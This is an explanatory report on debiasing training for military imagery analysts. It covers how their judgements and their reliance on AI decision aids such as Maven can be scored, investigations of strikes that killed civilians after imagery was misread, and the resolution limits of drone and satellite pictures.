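# Training Military Operators to Recognise Cognitive Biases in Remote Imagery Analysis

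## What do imagery analysts and drone crews do, and how can their judgements be scored?

Armed forces watch the ground through cameras on drones, aircraft and satellites, and people far from the scene use the pictures to decide who or what is there. Imagery analysts interpret these still or moving pictures and report what they show. A report can start or stop an attack, and some mistaken reports have led to civilian deaths. Investigators have traced several of those mistakes partly to how people interpreted the pictures. In its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, the US Department of Defense told its services and intelligence organisations to review how they train imagery analysts, as one way to counter cognitive biases. Instruction or practice with that aim is called debiasing training.

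It is hard to establish whether bias training works, because few researchers have tested serving imagery analysts. Much of the evidence comes instead from students, cadets and members of the public working on simplified tasks. The scoring is also easy to get wrong, because a course can make an analyst's reports look far more accurate without making the analyst any better at telling threats from harmless vehicles such as farm trucks.

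### From the camera to the commander

Suppose a drone crew watches a pickup stop beside a walled compound at dusk and a man lift something long out of the back. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, a review by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues of psychological stress in this line of work, describes a typical crew as a pilot, a sensor operator, who works the camera and weapons controls, and a mission intelligence officer, who communicates with analysts elsewhere and with the agencies that the flight serves. All three may be in the United States, several thousand miles from the compound.

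The sensor operator makes the first judgement by choosing where to point the camera and how far to zoom, though this may not feel like a judgement. Zooming in shows the man more clearly but pushes the road behind him out of the frame. If children are walking up that road, they are a blind spot, meaning something relevant that the sensor, the software or the viewer fails to register. As it gets dark, the operator may switch to infrared, which makes the man stand out by his body heat but removes the colour of everything around him.

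The drone sends full-motion video, which is continuous video of the ground, watched live or recorded. Imagery analysts at other bases see the same feed. They can replay it and compare it with older pictures of the compound, and they usually send the crew their conclusions in a few typed words, such as "one adult male, possible weapon". The mission intelligence officer passes the message to the pilot and the sensor operator, and someone relays it to the commander. A word such as "possible" can be left out at any of these steps, and the people further along then receive a firmer statement than the analyst made.

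The commander often has the video too, along with other intelligence and any reports from nearby troops, and decides with advisers' help whether to strike, wait or look again. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, in UK targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law and the policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all. Neither adviser's answer is much use if the long object in the video is a shovel that has been mistaken for a weapon.

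Most shifts are less dramatic. Norrholm and colleagues describe routine surveillance in which a crew may follow one person's daily movements for days or months, in what the military calls a "pattern of life" mission, with an occasional strike followed by damage assessment. Threats are therefore rare among the things an analyst looks at, which matters a great deal for scoring.

Analysts also have far more imagery than they can examine. The US Air Force went from about 5 drone patrols a day in 2004 to 65 a day in 2014, according to the same review. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan there were more cameras than trained analysts available to watch them, and some footage was never reviewed. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS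 in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's imagery.

### Where the software comes in

Armed forces turned to decision aids because of that backlog. A decision aid is software that flags, labels or recommends, and leaves a person to accept or reject its output. The best-known example began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to sort through drone footage with software. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data on one map.

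According to CSIS, a computer-vision model (software trained on many example images to find and name objects) searches live drone or satellite video and puts a yellow box around a possible target. A human analyst then confirms or rejects the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user can then select the boxed object, compare by time, distance and fuel the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. The software therefore affects the analyst, by suggesting where to look and what the object is, and later the commander, by proposing what to do about it.

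*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to describe the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most US cameras were trained on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human viewers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and his two friends, both killed, were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not establish who was in it.

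Use of Maven grew sharply in 2026 with Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's artificial intelligence chief, credited Maven with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. It also cites another official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. The whole Marine Corps had access from October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The office in charge of Maven has since become the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order on terminology. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, could not get the Pentagon to confirm who now directs Maven.

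Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. Klare (2026) notes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officers are supposed to review every target before a strike, but critics fear that the review becomes a formality at this pace. In the campaign's worst known error, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day and killed more than 170 people. Klare thinks the most likely cause was a military map that nobody had updated since the building stopped being part of a base. It is unclear whether software contributed, so the error does not show whether the critics are right.

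CSIS judges that the system can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour. Its evidence is that in army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the output of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. This measures speed and manpower, but not the rate of correct identification. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) quotes Stanley telling a conference in May that humans and machines both make mistakes, and that the best team of the two should make fewer. Testing whether the team meets that aim requires defining the kinds of mistake and counting them.

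### Names for the errors

When ten analysts estimate the height of a figure on a grainy video, some of their error is random. If their guesses scatter evenly around the true height, averaging them removes most of the error. Averaging does not remove an error that all ten share, such as leaning towards an adult's height because they usually see adults at that site. This kind of systematic departure from sound judgement is called a cognitive bias.

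Confirmation bias means seeking or interpreting evidence to fit what one already believes. An analyst who has heard that a bomb is about to leave a certain house sees a man load heavy containers into a car, and reports that they hold explosives. Without the warning, the same analyst might have thought they held water. The US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, is a much-discussed example of broadly this kind of misreading.

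Automation bias is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to two kinds of error. If the software labels a grain truck as a missile launcher and the analyst confirms the label without checking, researchers call this an error of commission. If the software misses a real launcher and the analyst scrolls past because nothing is marked, it is an error of omission. Accepting a wrong label does not by itself prove bias, since even an analyst who relies on a very accurate aid only as much as its record supports will sometimes accept its mistakes.

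The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. An analyst who saw the software mistake a shadow for a vehicle last week may overrule it today when it correctly identifies an ambulance. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

The legal scholar Shiri Krebs places these biases in a wider scheme. She divides the difficulties of aerial imagery into technical, cognitive and human-technical.

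- The technical difficulties belong to the equipment and would exist whoever was watching. The camera covers one area for one stretch of time, infrared loses the colour that identifies a red cross on a roof, there is often no sound, and sensors break down.
- The cognitive difficulties belong to people and would arise with any source of information. Confirmation bias distorts the reading of a written report as readily as that of a video.
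- The human-technical difficulties arise, or get worse, when people work through the equipment. Automation bias is one. Moving pictures also draw attention away from a typed or spoken message that contradicts them, crews can lose the habit of judging without the sensor, and the view from above strips the people below of the detail that would mark them out as individuals.

Krebs built the scheme partly on military investigations of four US and Israeli operations that went wrong, so it shows how errors can arise but not how often they do. She also stresses that the difficulties interact. For example, infrared removes the colour of a man's clothes, viewers fill the gap with what they expected to see, and the vividness of the result makes them less likely to ask for another source. Separating the difficulties is still useful for course designers, because teaching cannot make an infrared camera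 show colour but might get an analyst to remember that the colour is missing and say so in the report.

### Scoring the analyst

Scoring a judgement requires ground truth, which is a record of what was really there, established independently of the image reading. Operations rarely provide it. Troops may never reach the site of a strike, and nobody goes back to inspect the vehicles that an analyst judged harmless, so many missed threats stay hidden. Researchers therefore tend to use staged scenes or archived images with known answers.

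When threats are rare, an analyst who judges most vehicles correctly can still raise more false alarms than correct reports. Suppose 20 of 1,000 vehicles are threats, and an analyst catches 90% of the threats but wrongly flags 5% of the 980 harmless vehicles. The result is 18 threats reported, 2 misses (threats not reported) and 49 false alarms (harmless vehicles reported as threats). Only 18 of the 67 reports, or about 27%, are correct.

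Now the analyst takes a course on cognitive bias and returns to a similar set of 1,000.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Threats caught, of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Misses | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms, of 980 harmless vehicles | 49 | 8 |
| Share of reports that are right | 27% | 64% |
| Share of all vehicles judged correctly | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A course organiser could truthfully say that false alarms fell by more than 80% and that overall accuracy rose. But overall accuracy is close to worthless here, because someone who never reported anything would miss every threat and still judge 98.0% of the vehicles correctly, which is better than the analyst did before the course.

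Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, separates sensitivity from the decision threshold, which these counts mix together. Sensitivity is how well a person tells targets from non-targets, and the decision threshold is how much evidence the person needs before saying "target". In this theory, each vehicle gives the analyst an impression of some strength, from "obviously harmless" to "obviously a threat". Impressions from harmless vehicles form one bell curve, and impressions from threats form a second curve of the same width, centred higher on the scale. The curves overlap, so errors are unavoidable. The analyst sets a threshold on the scale and reports any vehicle whose impression exceeds it.

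Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. With H for the proportion of threats caught and F for the proportion of harmless vehicles flagged,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Before the course H is 0.90 and F is 0.05, so d′ = 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. Afterwards H is 14/20 = 0.70 and F is 8/980, about 0.008, which gives 0.52 − (−2.40), again about 2.9. The curves have stayed where they were. The threshold has moved up by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the analyst, no better than before at recognising a threat, has become more reluctant to report one. Had the course left the 18 catches alone and still cut the false alarms to 8, d′ would have risen to about 3.7, and one could say that the analyst had learned to see better.

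A higher threshold may still be what the commander wants. In this example the course removed 41 false alarms and added 4 misses, or about ten fewer false alarms for each extra miss. That trade is probably a good one if a false alarm can lead to a strike on a family car, but probably a terrible one if the analyst is looking for roadside bombs ahead of a convoy and a false alarm delays the convoy by twenty minutes. Either way, the organisers could have achieved the same effect more cheaply by telling the analyst to be more careful about reporting.

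The method assumes that impressions form two neat curves of equal width, which real impressions may not do. The figures are also unreliable with only 20 threats, since catching one more after the course would have raised d′ from 2.9 to 3.1. A reliable test needs many more threats than an ordinary week of surveillance contains.

### Scoring reliance on a decision aid

When software gives advice, how people use that advice can also be scored. The usual method is to have people answer alone, show them the advice and let them change their answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings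 and tail. This task only partly resembles imagery analysis, and the cadets were students. Kahn and colleagues counted following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion. They did not measure errors of omission.

Error rates like these depend heavily on which trials are counted. The cadets followed wrong advice from the software in 3.9% of the scored trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. But those trials include the ones where the advice was right, so nobody could make that error. In the wrong-advice trials alone, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

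The aversion figures, 44.4% and 45.1%, need more caution. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when a person switched answers. Their totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are close to the roughly 524 and 1,560 that the design would yield if they included every easier trial with software advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If they did, a cadet who was right from the start, saw the software agree and kept the same answer was counted as averse, and the 44.4% is a poor measure of distrust. A cleaner measure would use only the trials in which the advice conflicts with the first answer.

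The score should count both wrong recommendations accepted and right ones rejected, for the same reason that it should count both misses and false alarms. For example, in 100 such conflicts, the software might be right in 70 and wrong in 30. Before a course on automation bias, an analyst accepts 63 of the 70 right recommendations and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Afterwards, the analyst accepts 49 and 6. Acceptance of wrong advice has dropped from 50% to 20%, so the course would look successful if a study measured only that. Yet if the choice is simply between threat and no threat, the analyst's correct answers have fallen from 78 to 73. The course made the analyst more suspicious of the software's advice in general, which reduced accuracy because the advice was usually right.

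### What a fair test of a course needs

Even a real rise in sensitivity after a course does not show that the course caused it. The analyst may have improved through practice on the first test, or the second set of images may have been easier. A control group that takes both tests but skips the course shows how much of the gain would have happened anyway, provided people are assigned to the groups at random. The West Point comparison did not use random assignment. The cadets got 77% of the practice trials right, compared with 52% for the public. They also knew more about artificial intelligence, were mostly men, and took part in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but say they cannot prove it.

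A test on the day of the course measures what people can do while the lesson is fresh, but an armed force needs the effect to last for months, which is called retention. Transfer is whether the training also carries over to tasks that people did not practise. It can fail even between similar tasks, such as identifying trucks in a desert and identifying trucks in a town, and classroom exercises differ even more from work on a live feed. An analyst may define confirmation bias perfectly in a written test and still, with a commander waiting for an answer, judge the long object in a man's hands to be the rifle that everyone expected.

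## What have misread images led to, and what did investigators blame?

On 29 August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians. Two military investigations reconstructed the day, and enough of their findings are public to trace the misreading almost hour by hour. Five other cases, from Afghanistan, Gaza and Iran, show other ways images can mislead the people who act on them.

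### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before the strike, an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 Afghans at Kabul airport. In a press briefing published as CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, said his forces received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of them conflicting, in the 36 hours before the strike. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla.

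As many as six drones were watching a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla pulled up at 8:52 a.m. Two men got out, took a bag from a third man and drove off, and the drones followed. At 9:35 the car reached the office of Nutrition and Education International, the US aid organisation that employed Ahmadi. At about 11:20, as men finished unloading bags and jugs there, US forces received a report that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. In the afternoon men loaded the car again, and it left at 3:47, dropping off its passengers one by one. At 4:51 it backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day, and the missile hit it at 4:53.

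By then the strike cell, the team in Qatar running the operation, had interpreted nearly everything the driver did as part of a plot. Some of those interpretations appear in 66 redacted pages of Central Command's investigation, which the military released after a lawsuit (JURIST, *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan*, 2023). Others come from McKenzie and from a former official's critique in Just Security, *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

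| On the video | How the strike cell read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at a watched compound | The car in the warnings | An aid worker's car, of the commonest model in Afghanistan |
| A bag changing hands | A bag like the one in the airport attack | A laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
| Many stops, with men getting in and out | "Evasive" driving by members of a cell | An aid worker's day, including stops at his office |
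| Men loading containers with care | Explosives | Water, for a home with an unreliable supply |
| A gate closing and a man approaching the car | A staging point and a fellow plotter | A family's courtyard and Ahmadi's cousin |
| A large fireball after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank behind it |

After commanders had approved the strike, a report not based on video said that the target would put off his attack until the next day. This should have mattered a great deal, because the case for striking at once rested on an imminent threat. But the people involved had the car in view, did not want to lose it, and went ahead. Just Security also cites press reports that CIA analysts saw signs of children before the strike, but worked in a different place from the strike cell and did not get word to it in time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the supporting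 teams could add context only through a secure text chat.

Analysts told Central Command's investigators that trees and an overhang blocked some views of the courtyard and that the video quality made civilians hard to identify. One noticed movement from the house, but too late to react. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, later found that a child was visible two minutes before the launch, and that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before it. The car had been in the courtyard for only about two minutes, so the analysts had very little time to see who was around it. McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", because the cell had watched the car for eight hours. Seven of the dead were children. Three of them were two or three years old, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group.

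The military defended the strike at first. On 1 September the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous", although Central Command officials had already assessed civilian deaths internally, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September. Said then interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part directly. In his public summary, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of law.

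Said told reporters he thought the intelligence itself was probably sound, and that the failure came when people tied it to a particular house and a particular car. McKenzie, by contrast, had said that the compound definitely belonged to ISIS-K and that militants fired rockets from it the next day. If the analysts began with the wrong house, confirmation bias explains why they did not recover from the mistake but not how they made it, and a course on interpreting video would not have corrected the address.

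### Kunduz, Gaza and Uruzgan

On 3 October 2015, the crew of a US AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, killing 42 patients and staff. The crew were supposed to hit a "large building" from which the Taliban were firing. They had moved further away than planned because they thought they were under threat. This made their targeting less accurate, and the coordinates led the camera to an empty field. They searched nearby and found the hospital, about 300 metres to the south.

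The navigator doubted that it was the right place. The sensor operator then pointed the camera at the original coordinates again and this time saw the real target, which he thought looked like a county prison. With two candidates, the crew asked the troops on the ground for a better description. The description they received included an outer wall, several buildings and an "arch-shaped gate". The crew saw a gate with a covered overhang at the hospital, discussed whether it counted as an arch, and decided that it did.

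According to the published account, the crew looked for an arch at the hospital and stopped searching once they found something close to one. But a gate helps distinguish two buildings only if just one of them has it. The crew had also noticed that nobody at the compound was doing anything hostile, which was better evidence than the shape of a gate. It was two in the morning, and their infrared sensors could not show the coloured markings on the hospital. US investigators also listed twelve technical failures that night, including the loss of the aircraft's video and message links, so bias was at most one cause among many.

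On 16 July 2014, Israeli missiles killed four boys from the Bakr family, aged ten and eleven, at a beach in Gaza. Israeli forces had intelligence that Hamas fighters would gather at a harbour compound, and drone operators saw several figures run into it and judged them to be fighters. The first missile killed one boy. As the others fled, the operators asked over the radio where the compound ended, because they were worried about civilians on the public beach. They apparently got no answer, and a second missile killed three more boys.

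When the families went to court, the Israeli state argued that nobody could have recognised the figures as children from the drone's view, although photographs from the ground clearly showed that they were. A naval intelligence officer said that men and children run differently and that he had "a feeling" these were adults. If the state was right, the drone's view contained little or no information about age, and the judgement that the figures were adults must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the belief that only Hamas could enter the compound. The state also cited the drone's view as proof that the forces had checked for civilians, but it could not prove this if operators could not use it to distinguish boys from men.

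On 4 January 2009, Israeli soldiers ordered about 100 members of an extended family to shelter in the Al-Samouni house in Gaza. Early the next morning, five men went outside for firewood. People watching a grainy drone image mistook the long pieces of wood for rocket-propelled grenades, which Palestinian fighters had been using in the previous days. The army shelled the house, killing 21 people. The ground battalion knew who was inside, but this seems to have had no influence on how the commanders interpreted the image.

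This explanation comes from the Israeli military's own inquiry. A United Nations mission led by the judge Richard Goldstone had concluded that the attack on civilians was deliberate, but Goldstone later wrote that the cause was apparently a misread drone image. Most outsiders cannot check this because they have not seen the image.

On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew in Nevada tracked three vehicles in Uruzgan, southern Afghanistan, for more than three hours while a US special forces team operated some miles away. Imagery analysts in Florida who were watching the video reported possible children. Members of the crew disputed this, and by the time of the attack the "children" were being described as "adolescents". Helicopters fired on the vehicles, which were carrying civilians, and killed as many as 23 of them. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US investigation, blamed inaccurate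 and unprofessional reporting by the drone crew, and command posts that failed to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were no threat. More accurate image analysis in Florida would have done little to prevent the deaths, since the analysts had already reported possible children.

### The school in Minab

US missiles hit the girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites reporting by Drop Site News that at least 156 people died, 120 of them children. Other counts, including Klare's, differ somewhat. President Trump at one point blamed Iran without offering evidence, but a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible. According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, early findings reported in March attributed the strike to outdated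 targeting information.

Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on artificial intelligence as contributing factors. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeats that finding. It makes a role for software much more likely than it seemed in the spring, but it is a press account of an unpublished inquiry. The Pentagon has not disclosed what the software recommended, how reliable it normally was, or what its users checked. Without those facts, nobody can tell whether this was automation bias or reasonable use of a tool that had been given bad data.

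There was still no final report by mid-October 2026. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Lawmakers in both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release.

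If the reports of stale information are right, the error at Minab was of a different kind from the misreading of video in Kabul, because an analyst could have interpreted an old picture of the site correctly and still approved a school as a target. Checking the picture's date would have helped more than examining it more closely.

### What six failures can prove

All six cases are known because civilians died and someone outside the chain of command, usually a journalist, a relative or an aid organisation, pressed for an explanation. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often biased readings lead to a wrongful strike. Analysts may interpret ambiguous acts to fit a warning just as readily when the warning is true, and nobody investigates those strikes. McKenzie told reporters that a strike in Nangarhar province a few days before the one in Kabul had been "very successful", and that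 his forces had stopped other attacks too. To find out whether confirmation bias makes a wrongful strike more likely, researchers would need to examine strikes reported as successful in as much detail as the failures.

A larger collection of failures has the same problem. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* drew on the Pentagon's own records of civilian casualties, so it is stronger evidence than six stories that a fault recurs. But those records, too, are of strikes that someone thought had gone wrong.

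The cases are also all false alarms. The airport bombing was the opposite error, a failure to detect a real threat, and one analyst told investigators that the risk of failing to prevent another attack "weighed heavily". The rules for the Kabul strike reportedly required "reasonable certainty" about the target, whereas many other strikes required "near certainty". Some of what happened may reflect this low threshold, which the military had partly chosen. A low threshold would lead to more strikes on innocent people even if every analyst read the video without bias. If so, the military should reconsider how much certainty to require rather than train analysts about bias.

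Hindsight makes the errors look more obvious than they were. The Pentagon has released the Kabul footage (News4JAX, *Pentagon releases first video of botched Kabul airstrike*, 2022), but anyone who watches it now knows to look for children. Said, the Air Force's inspector general, made this point about his own review, saying the child was "100 percent not obvious". That may be true, but it is also a convenient conclusion for someone in his position, and Just Security calls it remarkably generous, given that children were a well-known risk after two decades of such strikes. A fairer test would be to mix the clip with similar ones from empty courtyards and count how many trained analysts spot a child.

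Confirmation bias can make an analyst much more confident without any new evidence. Suppose the intelligence warning alone gave a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that Ahmadi's car held a bomb. If bombers and families without running water load containers into cars about equally often, seeing someone do it should leave those odds unchanged. But an analyst who takes the containers for explosives because of the warning, and then counts the explosives as fresh support for the warning, might double the odds. If the analyst treated five such acts this way, the odds would rise to 32 to 9, a 78% chance of a bomb, even though the video had added no real information.

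Confirmation bias is a real mechanism, and the long list of innocent acts in the Kabul record fits it well. But if the reports had seemed good enough to justify the 78% figure at 8:52 a.m., an analyst could have reasoned flawlessly all day and still been wrong. Both explanations lead to the same final judgement. To tell them apart, investigators could have shown the footage to analysts who had not heard about a white Corolla and asked what the men were loading. The public summary of Said's inquiry mentions no such test. Without one, confirmation bias is a plausible diagnosis, but it partly restates the fact that people expected a bomb and wrongly thought they saw one.

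### Does the diagnosis excuse the institution?

Legal scholar Krebs objects to how armed forces use the term "bias". In *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, published in Articles of War, she writes that using cognitive insights to "explain—and excuse" military errors is a step forward, though not necessarily in the right direction. She worries that blaming bias locates the fault in the analyst's mind and leaves the way the military collects and uses drone video unexamined.

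The Kabul findings give her some support. Central Command's investigators called the errors unavoidable in the circumstances, yet the military had created several of those circumstances. It had put the strike cell and its supporting analysts in different places, connected them by chat, and failed to ensure that the cell knew where a US aid organisation had its office. Said's recommendations covered only urgent, defensive strikes in cities, but Just Security argues that the same methods of identifying targets underlie the whole drone programme. It also asks why, after twenty years of strikes, the military had no routine check on confirmation bias, such as a team assigned to argue against the main interpretation. The Intercept (2021) described the evidence behind such strikes as often "razor thin". Reducing bias among analysts would not resolve that complaint, because it concerns the standard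 of proof.

A diagnosis of bias can, however, make an institution do more. Said recommended a procedure against confirmation bias, better information sharing and a better check for civilians, all of which are the organisation's responsibility. The Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm also treats bias as something to counter. Said found no crime, but he left open the possibility that commanders would dismiss or retrain the people involved, or withdraw their credentials. Krebs herself wants inquiries to hold organisations rather than individuals responsible for such failures, partly because people are more willing to admit a mistake if it will not end their career.

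A finding of cognitive bias becomes an excuse only if the inquiry stops there. Armed forces know that people tend to see what they have been told to expect. If they let a strike go ahead without assigning anyone to question the interpretation, the people who designed the process share the blame with those who misread the video.

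## What can the picture and the software not show?

The Israeli state claimed that nobody could have recognised the Bakr boys as children from the drone's view. Engineers with access to the footage could roughly check that claim by working out how much ground each pixel covered and comparing it with the detail people need to tell one object from another. Armed forces have measured that threshold since the 1950s, mostly to choose cameras, and an analyst can use the same figures to decide which statements a picture supports.

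### How much detail is enough?

Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 cm, the camera records a single value for everything inside each 10 cm square, so smaller things blend into their surroundings. Separating two neighbouring objects takes at least two pixels, one for an object and one for the gap. The smallest spacing a viewer can make out, called the ground resolved distance, is therefore about 20 cm at best, and haze, blur and camera shake increase it.

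Distances like these are a better measure of the camera than of what an analyst can do with its pictures. In 1972, according to SpaceNews, John Hicks of the National Photographic Interpretation Center and Bob Kohler of the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites, set up a team that separated a picture's technical quality from its "interpretability". The result was the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 (useless) to 9. Analysts rate a picture by judging which familiar tasks they could do with it, according to the IRARS Committee's *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*. Visible-light and infrared pictures have separate lists of tasks, which FAS's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* sets side by side.

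| Level | Ground resolved distance | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5–9 m | Detect a large building, such as a hospital or factory (visible) |
| 6 | 40–75 cm | Identify the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck (visible) |
| 7 | 20–40 cm | Tell a saloon car from an estate car (infrared) |
| 8 | 10–20 cm | Identify a hand-held anti-aircraft missile (visible); identify a person's arms and legs (infrared) |
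| 9 | Under 10 cm | Read a truck's registration number (visible); identify shovels or rakes in an open truck (infrared) |

A picture at 10 cm per pixel falls at best on the border between levels 7 and 8. Most of the tasks concern aircraft, missiles, ships and vehicles. Only one, identifying arms and legs, concerns a person's body, and none concerns a person's age or intentions. A high rating therefore does not guarantee that an analyst can tell a fighter from a civilian.

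The Johnson criteria instead measure detail across the object. In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army scientist, tested how much detail volunteers needed to make out military targets. He counted the cycles (pairs of one dark and one light line) that a viewer could distinguish across the target. For a 50% chance of success, viewers needed about 1 cycle to detect that something of military interest was there, 4 to recognise its class, such as a jeep or a tank, and 6.4 to identify which member of the class it was. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) reports that Johnson meant these as rough figures for his own branch of the Army, but others soon adopted them widely.

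In 1974 Johnson and a colleague added a formula for other levels of detail. If N is the number of cycles across the target and N₅₀ the number that gives an even chance, then

P = rᴱ / (1 + rᴱ), where r = N/N₅₀ and E = 2.7 + 0.7r.

P is the chance that a typical viewer with plenty of time succeeds. Under this formula, raising P from 50% to 90% takes about 1.75 times as many cycles.

### One person at 10 cm per pixel

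A single still picture, taken from directly above, might show a person on open sand beside something long and dark. The body-measurement table *Shoulder breadth (bideltoid)* gives a median of 46.5 cm for British men and 39.5 cm for British women. At 10 cm per pixel, an adult with 45 cm shoulders spans four or five pixels, and a child with 33 cm shoulders spans about three. At two pixels per cycle, the adult spans 2.25 cycles and the child 1.65.

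| Johnson's task | Rough equivalent for a person | Chance, adult | Chance, child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | 97% | 87% |
| Recognition | It is a person | 14% | 7% |
| Identification | It is an adult, or a child | 4% | 2% |

Johnson worked with military targets such as jeeps and tanks, so these percentages apply only roughly to people. But they show that knowing who a figure is takes much finer resolution than noticing it. A 50% chance of identifying the adult would take about 3.5 cm per pixel, and a 90% chance about 2 cm.

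Measuring the shoulders more carefully would not help much. One British woman in twenty has shoulders no wider than 35.5 cm, which is only a quarter of a pixel wider than this child's, and a heavy coat adds about 4 cm. Boys' shoulders also widen by only about an eighth of a pixel per year between ages three and six. *Biacromial breadth in centimeters for persons 3-19 years*, a US survey, gives the average distance between their shoulder bones, a narrower measure than the one above, as 22.4 cm at age three and 26.3 cm at six.

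The long object is harder still to identify. A rifle 90 cm long and 5 cm wide covers nine pixels in one direction and half a pixel in the other. Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and the sand measures 180 and the rifle 20. A pixel that is half rifle and half sand records the average, 100. A grey plank of the same length, 10 cm wide and with a brightness of 100, produces the same row of nine pixels. If the rifle lies evenly across the border between two rows, it appears as two fainter rows of 140 and looks wider than it is. Analysts cannot tell the rifle from the plank using these pixel values alone, however long they look or however well they are trained.

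An analyst with only this picture could sort possible statements as follows.

| Statement | Does the picture support it? |
|---|---|
| "An object about the size of a person" | Yes, on open ground |
| "A long, thin, dark object next to it" | Yes, if it contrasts with the ground |
| "A white saloon car", if one is parked nearby | Probably, since a car is about 18 pixels wide and 45 long |
| "An adult male" | No |
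| "A rifle" | No |
| "Nobody else is present" | No, only that nobody is visible in the open part of the frame |

Other evidence, such as shadows, can justify some of the unsupported statements. When the sun is 45 degrees above flat ground, a 1.7 m adult casts a 17-pixel shadow and a 1.2 m child casts a 12-pixel shadow, a much clearer difference than in shoulder width. This method fails for a tall child and a short adult, or if the shadow falls across a wall. An analyst who uses it should report the shadow as the basis for the judgement.

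Experiments with hand-held objects also suggest that 10 cm is far too coarse for weapons. Adomeit (2012), in *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, filmed a person holding 13 different objects in front of the chest and asked 17 observers to name them. His preliminary standard requires 2.5 cycles across 24 cm to see that the person is carrying something, 3.5 to tell a type of weapon from civilian equipment, and 5 to name the object. These correspond to pixels of roughly 4.8, 3.4 and 2.4 cm. The camera faced the person, but a drone often films from above, where the head and shoulders may hide whatever is in the hands.

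### Limits that finer pixels do not remove

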